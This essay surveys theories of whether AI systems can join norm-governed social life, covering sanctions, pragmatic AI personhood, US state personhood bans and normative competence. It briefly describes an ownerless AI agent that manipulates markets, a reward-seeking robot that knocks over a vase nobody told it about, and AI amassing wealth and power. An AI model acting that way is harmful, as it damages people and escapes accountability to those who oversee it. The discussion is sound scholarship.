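# Whether AI systems can take part in norm-governed social life as people do

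## What it means to be held to a standard of appropriateness

People who live together hold one another to standards of conduct. They expect a customer to wait in line, a mourner to dress soberly and a juror to keep quiet about the case, and they respond to violations with anything from a raised eyebrow to a prison sentence. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have long studied these standards as social norms. AI programs that converse in ordinary language now answer customers, moderate forums and carry out tasks for their users, so they act in settings where these norms already apply. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system can take part in norm-governed social life as people do, answering to the norms and helping to uphold them, partly because they disagree about what taking part consists of.

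### Two accounts of a person

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) approach the matter by asking what a person is. Most of them work at the AI company Google DeepMind. They compare two answers from the philosopher John Haugeland, who traces them to Aristotle in *Heidegger on Being a Person* (1982). Aristotle described the human being as both a logical, or "word-using", animal and a political, or "community-participating", one.

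Later philosophers mostly built on the idea of humans as word-users. They took "logical" to mean "rational" and then used reason to explain everything else. Descartes held that people can talk because they can reason, and Hobbes tried to show that living in a commonwealth is rational. Haugeland reads Martin Heidegger as starting instead from communal life and using it to explain language, tools and the rest.

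It is hard to see how creatures could be political, in any interesting sense, before they could reason or speak. Haugeland replies with a thought experiment about animals that can perceive one another and alter one another's habits, and that have an inborn tendency to imitate their neighbours and censure those who deviate. Their habits form clusters without any animal deciding where, much as cattle that merely like company end up in herds. Because the animals censure whoever strays from a cluster, straying becomes improper as well as unusual. The young pick up the habits of the old, so the pattern outlives its members. Haugeland calls these clusters norms, and his account of them doesn't assume thought or language.

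His account also separates people from equipment. A screwdriver has a proper use, and someone who gouges a wall with it misuses it, but nobody censures the screwdriver. People are what he calls "units of accountability", and what such a unit is made of does not matter. He imagines a community whose members are whole beehives. One bee visits a forbidden flower. If stinging any of her sisters makes the entire hive give up such visits, then the hive is the wrongdoer, because it takes the punishment and changes its ways, just as a child who steals with its fingers learns from a smack elsewhere. On this 1982 account, a machine such as a chatbot could count as equipment or as a unit of accountability, because people buy and use it as equipment but also scold it, and it may alter its replies when they do.

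Leibo and colleagues think that machines have already met or even passed the word-using standard, depending on what one measures. One might object that fluency is better evidence of word use than of reason, and the older account combines the two. But even fully meeting the older standard would not settle whether a machine is held to a standard of appropriateness. A program can write faultless paragraphs about queueing without taking part in the practice, since nobody expects it to wait, nobody would glare at it, and its own disapproval would count for nothing. Leibo and colleagues call its status here murky, because membership of a political community depends partly on who does the recognising. The question is therefore at least as much about human beings as about the properties of an AI system.

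In this debate, a political actor is any member of a community that must settle how its members will live together, provided it answers to the standards they share. It need not vote or hold office. Leibo and colleagues contrast this picture with alignment, which in AI research usually means getting a system to do what the person in charge of it intends. They argue that applying alignment to a whole society suggests that people share some deep goal and disagree only through misunderstanding. They believe that people's disagreements are real and permanent, and that societies hold together anyway because they have ways to settle or avoid conflict. One of the main ways is a shared sense of what is appropriate.

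### The café queue

A man walks into a café, passes six people in line and orders at the till. Someone glares at him. The woman at the front tells him there is a queue. The barista refuses to serve him until he goes to the back.

*Appropriateness* is what a community or relationship prescribes and forbids in conduct, speech and dress for a given situation. It depends on the setting and a person's role in it. For example, a barista may walk past a line of six customers to reach the till, and guests at a party don't need to line up for the drinks table.

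A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, a definition Leibo and colleagues take from the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan. A different source must have led to a different copy, and people must copy the pattern mainly because others have done it before, not because it works better than the alternatives. Standing in single file meets this definition if the same customers would have taken numbered tickets in a town where everyone had always done that. To make the idea exact, Leibo and colleagues imagine replacing an actor's memories of people saying "hello" with memories of people saying "duck duck duck". An actor sensitive to convention would start greeting people that way, and the switch would be more likely the larger the share of memories replaced.

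Every convention has a *scope*, the set of people who reproduce it. In a talk on the same theory, *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Leibo (2025) gives the example of a couple's pet name, which works as a name for only two people. Queueing has what the theory calls generic scope, meaning it holds across a society, including among people who have never met.

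Precedent alone will not stop a man in a hurry. That takes a *sanction*, an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. The glare, the rebuke and the refusal of service are all sanctions, and so is a grateful nod to the customer who points out where the line ends. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to a sanction by comparing two states of memory. Let $m$ be what an actor remembers, $o$ what it now observes, $a$ an action open to it, and $z$ the picture of the situation that it forms from $o$ and $m$. Let $m'$ be the same memory with one change: on at least one remembered occasion when somebody did $a$, a disapproving signal followed. The actor is sensitive to that signal if

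$$p(a \mid z(o,m')) < p(a \mid z(o,m)),$$

which is to say that remembering the disapproval makes the action less probable. The "somebody" can be anyone. A customer who watched the man trudge to the back of the line is less likely to push in next week, though no one has ever glared at her. The inequality also contains no term for pain, fear or reward. This lets Leibo and colleagues apply it to a person and a language model alike, and it gives an opening to anyone who thinks that a sanction without a sting is not much of a sanction.

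Leibo and colleagues call behaviour *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctioning with generic scope encourages it or discourages its opposite. Waiting one's turn is a norm because strangers would disapprove of pushing in, each in the way that others do. Only the sanctioning has to be conventional, and the behaviour can have other reasons. People admire skilled woodworking, for example, but a woodworker cuts a joint in a certain way because it holds. Behaviour can also be conventional without being normative. A manufacturer threads its bolts to fit the nuts already in circulation, and it needs no social disapproval to keep doing so.

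People can disapprove of almost anything, so the content of a norm can be arbitrary. Game theorists reach the same conclusion by treating norms as equilibria, outcomes in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their behavior. Leibo's example is a guest who wears hot pink to a funeral, which harms no one but might provoke righteous anger. He calls enforced norms "silly rules" when their content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, and he says people often find it hard to tell which parts of their own morality are silly rules.

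Some norms are *explicit*, meaning that people can state them as rules in words the whole community shares. Examples include laws, proverbs and a sign that reads "Please queue here". Others are *implicit*, meaning that people recognise instances of them but could not agree on a statement of the standard. For example, regulars can tell when a customer has left too large a gap to still be in the queue, but they would give different answers if someone asked for a figure. Leibo and colleagues cite research on conversation in which Japanese participants sat farther apart than Venezuelans, with Americans in between, although hardly anyone learns such distances as a rule. Explicit and implicit norms can also conflict. On a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour, drivers may expect one another to do 75 and honk at a motorist who obeys the sign.

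### Strangers and friends

Two friends agree that whoever reaches the café first will hold a place in line for the other. The arrangement is proper between the two of them, and either can end it at any time. But the people behind them in line never agreed to it, and may well object when the second friend joins.

Leibo and colleagues draw a similar contrast. What is appropriate between friends or relatives depends on their history. Friends take turns paying for dinner, or trade insults that both hear as jokes, and a single betrayal can change what each may properly say to the other. Norms among strangers do not depend on such histories, and nobody can change them alone. Many people must change their behavior together, though not always a majority. In one experiment that Leibo and colleagues cite, a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority had grown to about a quarter of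 its members. A friend who feels cheated complains on her own behalf, whereas norms among strangers depend heavily on enforcement by people with no stake in the case.

Leibo admits that reserving the word "norm" for dealings between strangers is a choice of vocabulary. Some theorists also use it for the habits that two partners build up over repeated dealings. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a later statement of the theory, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) regard those theorists as talking about something else. The choice affects how AI systems are classified. A companion chatbot, which remembers its user's birthday and aims at rapport, falls under the logic of friendship, while norms govern a customer-service system, which meets the public much as a shopkeeper does. Some products are hard to place because they are sold as services but also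 try to build a relationship with the user.

### How people sanction one another

Sanctions in the 2026 paper range from imprisonment to smiles, frowns and gossip. Most everyday sanctioning takes little effort. Leibo and colleagues suspect that the most common sanction is simply voicing an opinion about how people in some role should behave, whether or not anyone in that role hears it. When citizens call a president's conduct appalling over dinner, the president will probably never hear it, but their remarks affect what their listeners expect of presidents and what those listeners will later condemn.

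Third parties do much of the enforcing of norms, and they start young. Studies that Leibo and colleagues review found that children of two and three infer a norm after seeing it in action once and protest when others break it, and that six-year-olds will give something up to punish selfishness between children they do not know. Among the Turkana, herders in north-west Kenya who raid other groups for cattle, peers enforce the norm of bravery. The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd told Turkana participants stories about a warrior who had let his raiding party down, and asked whether they would criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or refuse him a daughter in marriage. Participants endorsed such sanctions more often when the man was a coward than when he was unskilled. These were answers to hypothetical stories, not observed punishments, but they help distinguish breaking a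 norm from performing badly. A complaint that a chatbot has got a sum wrong is a complaint about bad performance.

People often sanction others to show which group they belong to rather than to teach. Social media makes this very easy. Thousands can share a post condemning a stranger, and together they inflict a punishment that none of them would have chosen alone. Whether or not a sanction is meant to teach, onlookers learn from it what the group condemns.

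People may learn little from any single sanction. A man who is glared at in a café can tell that something is wrong, but not whether it is his place in the line, his loud phone call or his muddy boots. Silence, avoidance and exclusion convey even less, since the target may not notice them for some time. The man has to work out the rest from what he already knows about cafés. People with a common background do this so easily that they mostly notice the skill only when it fails. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, living with an Inuit community in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to apply increasingly strong sanctions before she understood. Convention also determines which gestures count as disapproval, but these conventions are usually shared more widely than any particular norm, so members of a society who disagree about what deserves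 outrage can still recognise it.

If glares fail, the café owner can ban the man, and if he won't leave, she can call the police. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and forests, listed graduated sanctions like these among the features of the successful ones. Law provides the harshest sanctions, but it does not require a police force. In medieval Iceland, courts decided who was guilty and left the victim to collect the fine, though a victim too weak to collect it could sell the claim to someone stronger. Following the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart, Leibo and colleagues distinguish law from informal norms by its procedures for deliberate change, such as a legislature's power to repeal a statute.

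### Where a machine would fit

Suppose an office sends a robot to the café to fetch its coffees. To decide whether the robot can take part as a human customer does, we need to answer four questions. Can it learn the norms, including those that no sign states? Can people sanction it, so that whatever they rebuke answers for the offence and behaves differently afterwards? May it sanction others, for example by telling a man who cuts in front of it to go to the back? And will the people in the queue accept that it has a place in line, or will they step round it as they would a trolley?

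Ordinary adults tend to be both answerable to their community's norms and guardians of them, and Haugeland's account makes this true of every normal member. A machine can help enforce a norm without being answerable to it, as a speed camera does. A language model might correctly predict every reaction in a café, and everyone there might still regard it as a piece of equipment.

The answers may also vary with who sanctions whom, and Leibo and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, humans sanction machines but not the reverse, either through explicit corrections or through cues such as a user's evident annoyance. In the second, humans and AI systems sanction each other. People might then learn their own community's norms from a machine, which Leibo and colleagues consider possible but not always desirable. In the third, AI systems interact with one another without direct human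 participation, and norms could develop in their own direction.

There are four competing positions on these questions. Leibo and colleagues hold that the community decides who takes part, a view closely related to the idea that personhood is a bundle of obligations people confer on one another. Others hold that taking part is a skill, the ability to read sanctions and adjust to them, and that a machine with this skill can take part. Sceptics answer that a machine cannot really be sanctioned, because it has nothing at stake that disapproval could threaten. A fourth group sets aside the machine's abilities and insists that the people and organisations behind it must answer for what it does.

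## The view that the community decides who takes part

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that a community confers the status of participant. On their view, a coffee-fetching robot has a place in the café queue if people treat it as having one, for example by glaring at a man who cuts in front of it and at the robot when it cuts in front of him. The status does not come from reason, feeling or any other quality in the robot, just as a banknote's value does not come from its ink.

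Leibo and colleagues call their approach pragmatism, after the philosophical tradition of William James and, more recently, Richard Rorty. James tested a dispute by asking whether settling it would make any practical difference. Leibo and colleagues apply this test to AI. They set aside the question of what a machine really is and ask which obligations it would be useful to assign to which system, and in which setting. They therefore offer no list of criteria that a machine must meet to count as a person.

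### A bundle that comes apart

Leibo and colleagues hold that a person has responsibilities, which are obligations to others, and rights, which are obligations that others have to the person. They explain both in terms of sanctions. An entity has a responsibility if others may properly sanction it for falling short, and it has a right if they may properly sanction whoever violates that right. It is a person when it is appropriate for strangers to regard it as having some rights and responsibilities. No individual can change what is appropriate among strangers, so neither a chatbot's maker nor a user can make it a person by declaring it one.

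The next step in the argument draws on research on property by Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that ownership is a bundle of separate entitlements that communities can split up. A villager may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues think personhood can be split up in the same way, and many historical examples support this. Children acquire rights and responsibilities gradually. Companies can own property and sign contracts, but they can't vote. Classical Confucian thought put responsibilities to family, community and state at the centre of the bundle and had no simple equivalent for "individual rights".

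If the rights and duties in the bundle can be separated, a community can give a machine some of them and withhold the rest. Leibo and colleagues call one such arrangement "sanctionability without suffrage". They also sketch a "Chartered Autonomous Entity", an AI agent with rights to go on existing, hold property and make contracts. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, operate transparently, avoid systemic harm and maintain itself. A temporary version would lose the right to go on existing and would have to delete itself under specified conditions.

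Some parts of the bundle may be hard to separate. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that an AI system without property has nothing to lose, so penalties cannot deter it. If they are right, a community that wants to fine an AI system must first let it own something, though it could still deny it the vote.

### The ship and the river

Leibo and colleagues rely on two existing cases in which the law treats something other than a human being as a person. One is the ship, which can be sued without anyone having to believe that it is conscious. If a freighter wrecks a pier and its owner is hidden behind shell companies in a country whose courts will not cooperate, suing the owner would probably achieve nothing. Maritime law therefore allows an action *in rem* ("against a thing"), in which the ship itself is the defendant and the court can arrest it. If the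 owners do not defend the ship and satisfy the claim, the court can order the sale of the vessel or its cargo and pay the claimant from the proceeds.

The other case is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. The law recognises the river as Te Awa Tupua, an indivisible living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people. This legal status includes no claim that the river is conscious. In Māori legal thought, relationships carry obligations, and the river has already met its obligations by shaping the lives and identity of the people beside it, who owe it guardianship in return. The government chose this status to improve governance where two legal traditions met.

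The ship's status consists mainly of responsibilities, while the river's consists mainly of what people owe to it. Leibo and colleagues imagine machines with either kind of status. A trading agent that ruins a supplier might need a status like the ship's. They also imagine a "generative ghost", an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries, messages and videos. Her family might come to feel about it as the Whanganui people feel about the river. After decades of its advice, her descendants might think it would be wrong to delete it, whether or not it could feel anything.

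These cases are good evidence that a community can give legal standing to almost anything, but weaker evidence about what can take part in social life. Arresting a ship doesn't change how the ship behaves, and the river depends on human guardians to act for it. Haugeland's beehive counted as a wrongdoer because punishing it changed how the whole hive behaved. Leibo and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that persist, remember past dealings and adapt, and such an agent might meet Haugeland's condition where a ship cannot. But then whether the machine takes part depends partly on a fact about the machine, as well as on the community's decision.

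### An agent that outlives its owner

Leibo and colleagues care about the ship mainly because of a problem they expect to become common. Someone builds an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, and then the builder dies. Years later the agent is still running, and it manipulates a market or breaks a supply chain. Its code came from open-source contributors around the world, none of whom knew what it would be used for. The victims can't find a person to hold responsible.

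The agent need not have started out as a criminal enterprise. Leibo and colleagues describe an AI system that people have come to trust to settle a certain kind of dispute. People could keep going to it after its owner is gone, and it could later become harmful because it or the world had changed.

One remedy is to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, such as an owner, who can sell, alter or destroy the agent, or a guardian, who has a duty to act in its interests. Leibo and colleagues think this fails in the cases that worry them most, where the sponsor has died or is hiding behind anonymous companies, or where control is spread across a network. They would have courts treat such an agent as they treat a ship. A court that ruled against the agent could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

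The comparison with ships has limits. Arresting a ship puts pressure on an owner who wants it back, but nobody may come forward for an ownerless agent. Software can also run in many places at once, unlike a ship. Seizing the agent's money would still compensate its victims, though a sceptic could reply that a court might seize abandoned money without treating anything as a person. The case for personhood is stronger when other people depend on the agent. Leibo and colleagues compare an AI system embedded in payments or supply chains to a bank that is too big to fail, and argue that legal personhood would give the government a way to intervene.

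All of this requires what they call *addressability*. An entity is addressable if it has a stable identity through which others can find it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. People have bodies, names and identity papers. A company has no body, so the law gives it a registration, a designated agent and a headquarters. An AI agent could have an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identifier.

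Which entity would have the address depends on who needs the address. To someone attached to a companion chatbot, the individual is a particular model and the history of their conversations. A court assigning liability would need to reach the whole operation, including the running software, its money and its registration.

People can't easily shed an identity, because it is hard to change their bodies and the people they know. An AI agent facing sanctions could copy itself and return under new credentials, as a dishonest director might close an indebted firm and open another. Leibo and colleagues therefore support a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh that certain AI systems should have to register as legal persons. The registration would serve as the agent's address and its permission to do business, and a court could revoke it.

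Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to run a register of AI agents. The first treats the agent as an individual, and the registrar checks who operates it and whether its code is what the operator claims. The second, loosely inspired by Confucian ethics, identifies the agent by its relationships, and the registrar checks who supervises it and which organisation it belongs to. If that agent caused harm, its supervisors might face penalties too. Either register would miss agents whose makers never sign up. Leibo and colleagues hope to exclude these agents by having the few companies that train large models demand credentials, but this would not stop someone running a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

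### States that have refused in advance

If communities confer personhood, they can also refuse it, and several American states have refused it to AI systems. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary that opposes the bans, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to ban AI personhood since 2022. By September 2026, four states had enacted them: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026.

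AI was almost an afterthought in the early laws. Idaho's predates ChatGPT, and the public debate at the time was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. Utah's grew out of a dispute over the Great Salt Lake. KPCW's *Lawmakers looking to close the door on legal personhood* (2024) reported that environmental groups were suing the state for doing too little to save the lake, and that the bill's sponsor wanted to stop anyone from claiming personhood for it.

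The resulting statute, the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, an inanimate object, a body of water, land, weather, a plant or a nonhuman animal, among other things. The list therefore includes the categories that the ship and the river belong to. The statute defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so the ban extends to a status like a company's. The wording is less clear about whether the ban would cover a much more limited status, such as only being open to lawsuits.

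Tennessee's law, which concerns only machines, excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records floor votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. The sponsors' announcement, Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentioned companies that had appointed AI chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office.

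Similar bills have stalled elsewhere. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said he may bring some of his ideas back, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order* (2026). KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reported that a Missouri Senate committee heard a bill in March that would declare AI "nonsentient" and bar it from owning property, marrying or directing a company. Neither Missouri nor Wisconsin, where legislators had considered a similar bill, was among the four states with a ban in September.

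Ohio's bill would also keep AI systems from managing bank accounts, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the House committee considering it. Late in 2026 he said none of the AI bills before his committee was ready for a vote, and News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* gave mid-December as the deadline.

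The bans have little immediate effect, since AI systems have no legal personhood in the United States. As the commentary in AI Frontiers points out, the bans mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood later. They fit Leibo and colleagues' account fairly well, because the legislators who passed them treated legal personhood as something a government can grant or withhold.

But a statute settles only explicit norms. Leibo and colleagues hold that legal persons come from explicit norms and moral persons from implicit ones, which no legislature controls directly. They mention American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who gave names and battlefield promotions to the robots in their units. Some risked their lives to protect a robot, although they knew it could not suffer. A ban on legal personhood would not have changed how those soldiers felt or what they expected of one another.

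### Whether personhood would shield companies

Maynard's reason for his Oklahoma bill is also a serious objection to Leibo and colleagues' proposal. He fears that if AI systems can be persons, companies will blame them. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), his example is a company that runs self-driving cars and blames a crash on the technology. He thinks AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would".

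Leibo and colleagues can reply that a machine can be made answerable without releasing its owner. Their proposal is aimed mainly at agents with no identifiable owner, where there is no company to shield, and under their individualist register the operator would still be pursued if one could be found. Banning personhood may not help much. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticises the state bills, argues that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, and that a ban does nothing to clarify a company's liability.

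Even so, one of Leibo and colleagues' own precedents supports Maynard. Under Roman law, a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, in which registered capital or insurance would cover damage done by an agent. If liability were capped as it was in Rome, a company could set aside a million dollars for an agent capable of doing a hundred million dollars' worth of harm, and the victims would bear any losses above the million.

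So the danger depends on whether the machine's liability is added to the company's or replaces it. A state can settle that without ruling on personhood. Since January 2026, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Companies might also exploit the rights in the bundle, according to the commentary in AI Frontiers. Software is easy to copy, so if AI persons could vote, a single company could create many voters. Unbundling handles this problem well, because a community can withhold the vote. It is less effective against the danger that AI systems will use property and contracts to accumulate wealth and power at everyone else's expense. If Salib and Goldstein are right, withholding property would also remove an AI system's reason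 to fear fines.

### Whether a community can be wrong

Claggett's bill is meant to keep companies liable, but he also argues for denying AI systems personhood on the grounds that they will "forever and always be non-sentient". Many philosophers who would reject his prediction share his assumption that standing depends on what an entity is like inside. Leibo and colleagues discuss two versions of this rival view.

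One version rests personhood on consciousness, so society must protect whatever can suffer and may hold responsible whatever consciously forms intentions. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of this version, since campaigners against factory farming can challenge many customary cruelties by asking whether an animal suffers. The other version rests personhood on reason, meaning the capacity to understand duties and to govern one's life by reasons. This idea underlies informed consent in medicine, which protects a competent patient's right to decide.

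Leibo and colleagues answer the appeal to reason with the example of the Whanganui River, which is a legal person although it cannot give informed consent to a dam. They answer the appeal to consciousness by imagining a man who names his own generative ghost, an AI modelled on him, as executor of his will. His heirs need to know whether it is faithful to his wishes, competent with money and hard to manipulate. Leibo and colleagues argue that whether it consciously intends anything makes no difference to how well it does the job. They also complain that people apply a double standard, treating the mere possibility of consciousness as enough to start a debate about rights but demanding impossible proof of it before assigning responsibilities.

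Defenders of the rival view can accept the river and the ship as useful legal devices, created for the benefit of people who do think and feel, and still insist that a child's claim not to be tortured doesn't depend on anyone's recognition. They can also defend the double standard. Mistakenly denying protection may allow real suffering, while mistakenly blaming a machine may let a guilty human go free, so when in doubt it is safer to grant protection but withhold blame.

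The child's claim raises the hardest problem for Leibo and colleagues. If a person is whoever the community treats as one, then it seems that people enslaved in a slaveholding society were not persons, and that abolitionists who called them persons were mistaken. Unbundling makes the problem worse. Leibo and colleagues note that legal systems treated escaped slaves as quasi-persons in order to assign responsibility for what they did. The bundle given to escaped slaves included responsibilities but left out most rights.

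They reply that pragmatism does not make whatever a community does right. Critics can judge one set of norms by another, by its consequences or by the reasons people give for it, and a demand for reform can appeal to shared norms. On this account, calling an enslaved man a person was an emphatic political claim that obligations to him should come before other considerations. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a *California Law Review* article, gives a modern example of criticism that appeals to a community's own norms. It notes that the states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people, and questions why the potential to become a person is enough for an embryo but not for an AI system that may come to share human characteristics.

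This reply shows how people can criticise a community's decision, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. Leibo and colleagues also say that any theory on which most people are irrational or immoral is untenable, which would rule out the view of an abolitionist in a society that overwhelmingly accepted slavery. It also matters who a status is useful to, not only whether it is useful. Communities usually don't consult the people they exclude, and Leibo and colleagues accept that power will influence who gets recognition. The appeal to consciousness does better here, because whipping someone hurts them whatever the community thinks.

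That advantage is hard to use for machines. Some experts think the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness, others think consciousness requires a living body, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* suggests they are unlikely to agree soon. A court hearing a case about an ownerless agent has to rule before the question is settled, though it may not need the answer to recover a victim's losses. The pragmatist case is therefore much stronger for giving machines responsibilities than for deciding whether to protect them. A later court can return money that an agent was wrongly ordered to pay, but if machines turn out to be capable of suffering, a community that ignored them because it was useful to do so will have done harm that no change of status can undo.

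## The view that taking part is a skill machines can have

Even if a community decides who takes part, it may care what a newcomer can do. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that AI agents will need *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust later behaviour. They think engineers can build this ability, provided that somebody also builds institutions whose judgments machines can read. They worry about what will happen to a democracy if AI agents run businesses, choose suppliers and answer complaints but can't tell what the people around them will accept.

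In her talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield (2025) claims that anyone dropped into any human community, at any point in history, could work out its rules by watching. That may overestimate newcomers. Jean Briggs was slow to understand her Inuit hosts, but she eventually did without a list of their norms.

Hadfield's example of a machine without this ability is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because its training didn't cover vases. A person earning a dollar a box would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she can imagine her employer docking her pay and her acquaintances deciding she is an idiot.

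### The trouble with a list of rules

An alternative is to write the norms down and train the machine to obey them, but the texts go out of date as norms change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines that learn norms from children's stories may learn parenting norms that people have since dropped, even when the stories are only ten years old.

Even an up-to-date list has gaps. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell imagine an agent that picks a retailer's suppliers by price, quality and reputation. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants its money before it delivers again. A third supplier offers to send funds to the agent's own crypto wallet. No employer could write instructions for every such case. People fill the gaps in their contracts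 by asking what law and custom would require, and when these are unclear they look to courts, colleagues or public opinion.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about the usual ways of giving values to a machine. A ranking of preferences can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation, but not the group's reasons, which one would need in a new case. Written principles don't constrain how a language model interprets them. One result, in their view, is an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

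### Why one objector is not enough

The theory behind normative competence comes from a model that Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. They sought to explain why people punish and how they come to punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people obey. A community whose members punish the same things also gets obedience, because people avoid what they expect others to punish.

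The community needs a *classification*, a shared labelling of acts as punishable or not. It need not be written down. Small foraging bands settle it by talking, and an outsider might discover it only by watching which tempting acts people avoid or are punished for. The community also needs ordinary members to enforce the classification by mocking, criticising or shunning offenders, even those who haven't harmed them personally. The model depends only on agents pursuing their own interests, not on human feelings, so Hadfield and her co-authors think it can cover machines.

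A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Take the man who walks past six people in the café. Suppose that pushing in is worth 10 to him and that each person who objects costs him 3. If he expects $n$ people to object, he does better to wait when

$$3n > 10.$$

Three objectors would reduce his payoff by 9, leaving him 1 ahead. Four would reduce it by 12, leaving him 2 behind. So he waits only if he expects at least four people to object, and if he does expect that, nobody has to object.

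The customers also weigh gains and losses. Suppose a customer loses 1 by showing she is ready to object, and gains 2 if the queue is orderly. If she expects exactly three others to be ready, her own readiness will make the queue orderly, so she gains more than she loses. If she expects only two others, she would lose 1 and gain nothing. Now suppose four of the six customers are ready and the other two never object. The queue stays orderly, and each of the four does her part because she expects the other three to do theirs.

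Then a robot takes the place of one of the four. It breaks no rules and always goes to the back of the line, but it never objects to anyone. With three possible objectors left, the man gains 1 by pushing in, so they can't deter him and none of them has a reason to be ready to object. Once they realise this, he can expect no objections, pushing in is worth the full 10, and the order collapses.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore want AI agents to punish rule-breakers as well as obey rules, for instance by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. If agents that never refuse such business took over much of the buying and selling that people now do, companies would have less reason to obey the law.

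The example doesn't explain why anyone objects when enough others are ready to. With five willing customers, each could keep quiet and leave it to the other four. People may object because they have an inborn taste for punishing wrongdoers, or because those who fail to punish may be punished themselves. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people also punish to signal that they still support the order and so keep it from collapsing. Of these reasons, only the inborn taste would be unique to humans.

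### Rulings that machines can read

In a larger and more varied community, people disagree more often about what counts as an offence, and they can't rely on one another to punish it. The community then needs elders, a court or some other authority to settle doubtful cases, which Hadfield calls a demand for law. This authority can work without police, as long as everyone expects everyone else to follow its rulings when deciding whom to punish. Hadfield and Weingast showed that its rulings must then have qualities including stability, generality, clarity and neutrality. Legal philosophers had already listed much the same qualities as marks of the rule of law. A trusted authority also lets a community change its rules without disorder.

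AI agents may be unable to consult institutions designed for people, or may make decisions too quickly to wait for them. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suggest adapting institutions that already serve computers. They suggest that the authorities that now certify websites' identities could also certify how an agent behaves, and withdraw the certificate if it misbehaves. They also propose "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizens, experts or jurors would write a standard, supply examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and answer agents' questions as they arise. A retailers' association could set one up to keep its members' agents from yielding to political pressure. The purchasing agent could then ask it whether it may drop the official's opponent. Democratic procedures, rather than AI developers, would determine who sits on these bodies.

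These institutions would help an agent learn what a community punishes, but an agent can know this and still misbehave. In the paper's formal definition of competence, $\theta$ stands for what a newcomer doesn't know about a community: how it classifies acts, how members respond to violations, and how they behave. An agent is $\epsilon$-competent across a range of communities if its average performance is within $\epsilon$ of what it could achieve if it knew $\theta$. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it and take the punishment, $\epsilon$ can't fall to zero. But a man who pushes in when he notices that everyone in the café is looking at a phone still satisfies this definition.

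So Hadfield and her co-authors add a separate property, *normative compliance*. They measure it by "sanction regret", roughly the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond the number expected in the community's equilibrium, whether or not the agent is caught. They liken this to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, the fair-minded observer whom a moral person imagines watching. The comparison is imperfect because Smith's moral person also avoids acts that deserve blame even when nobody blames them. In a town that punishes people for sheltering escaped slaves, for example, an agent with no sanction regret would turn the slaves away.

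### What silly rules are for

A newcomer can guess some norms in advance, such as a rule about sharing food. Silly rules are harder to guess because their content could be almost anything. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) tried to explain why communities have so many silly rules.

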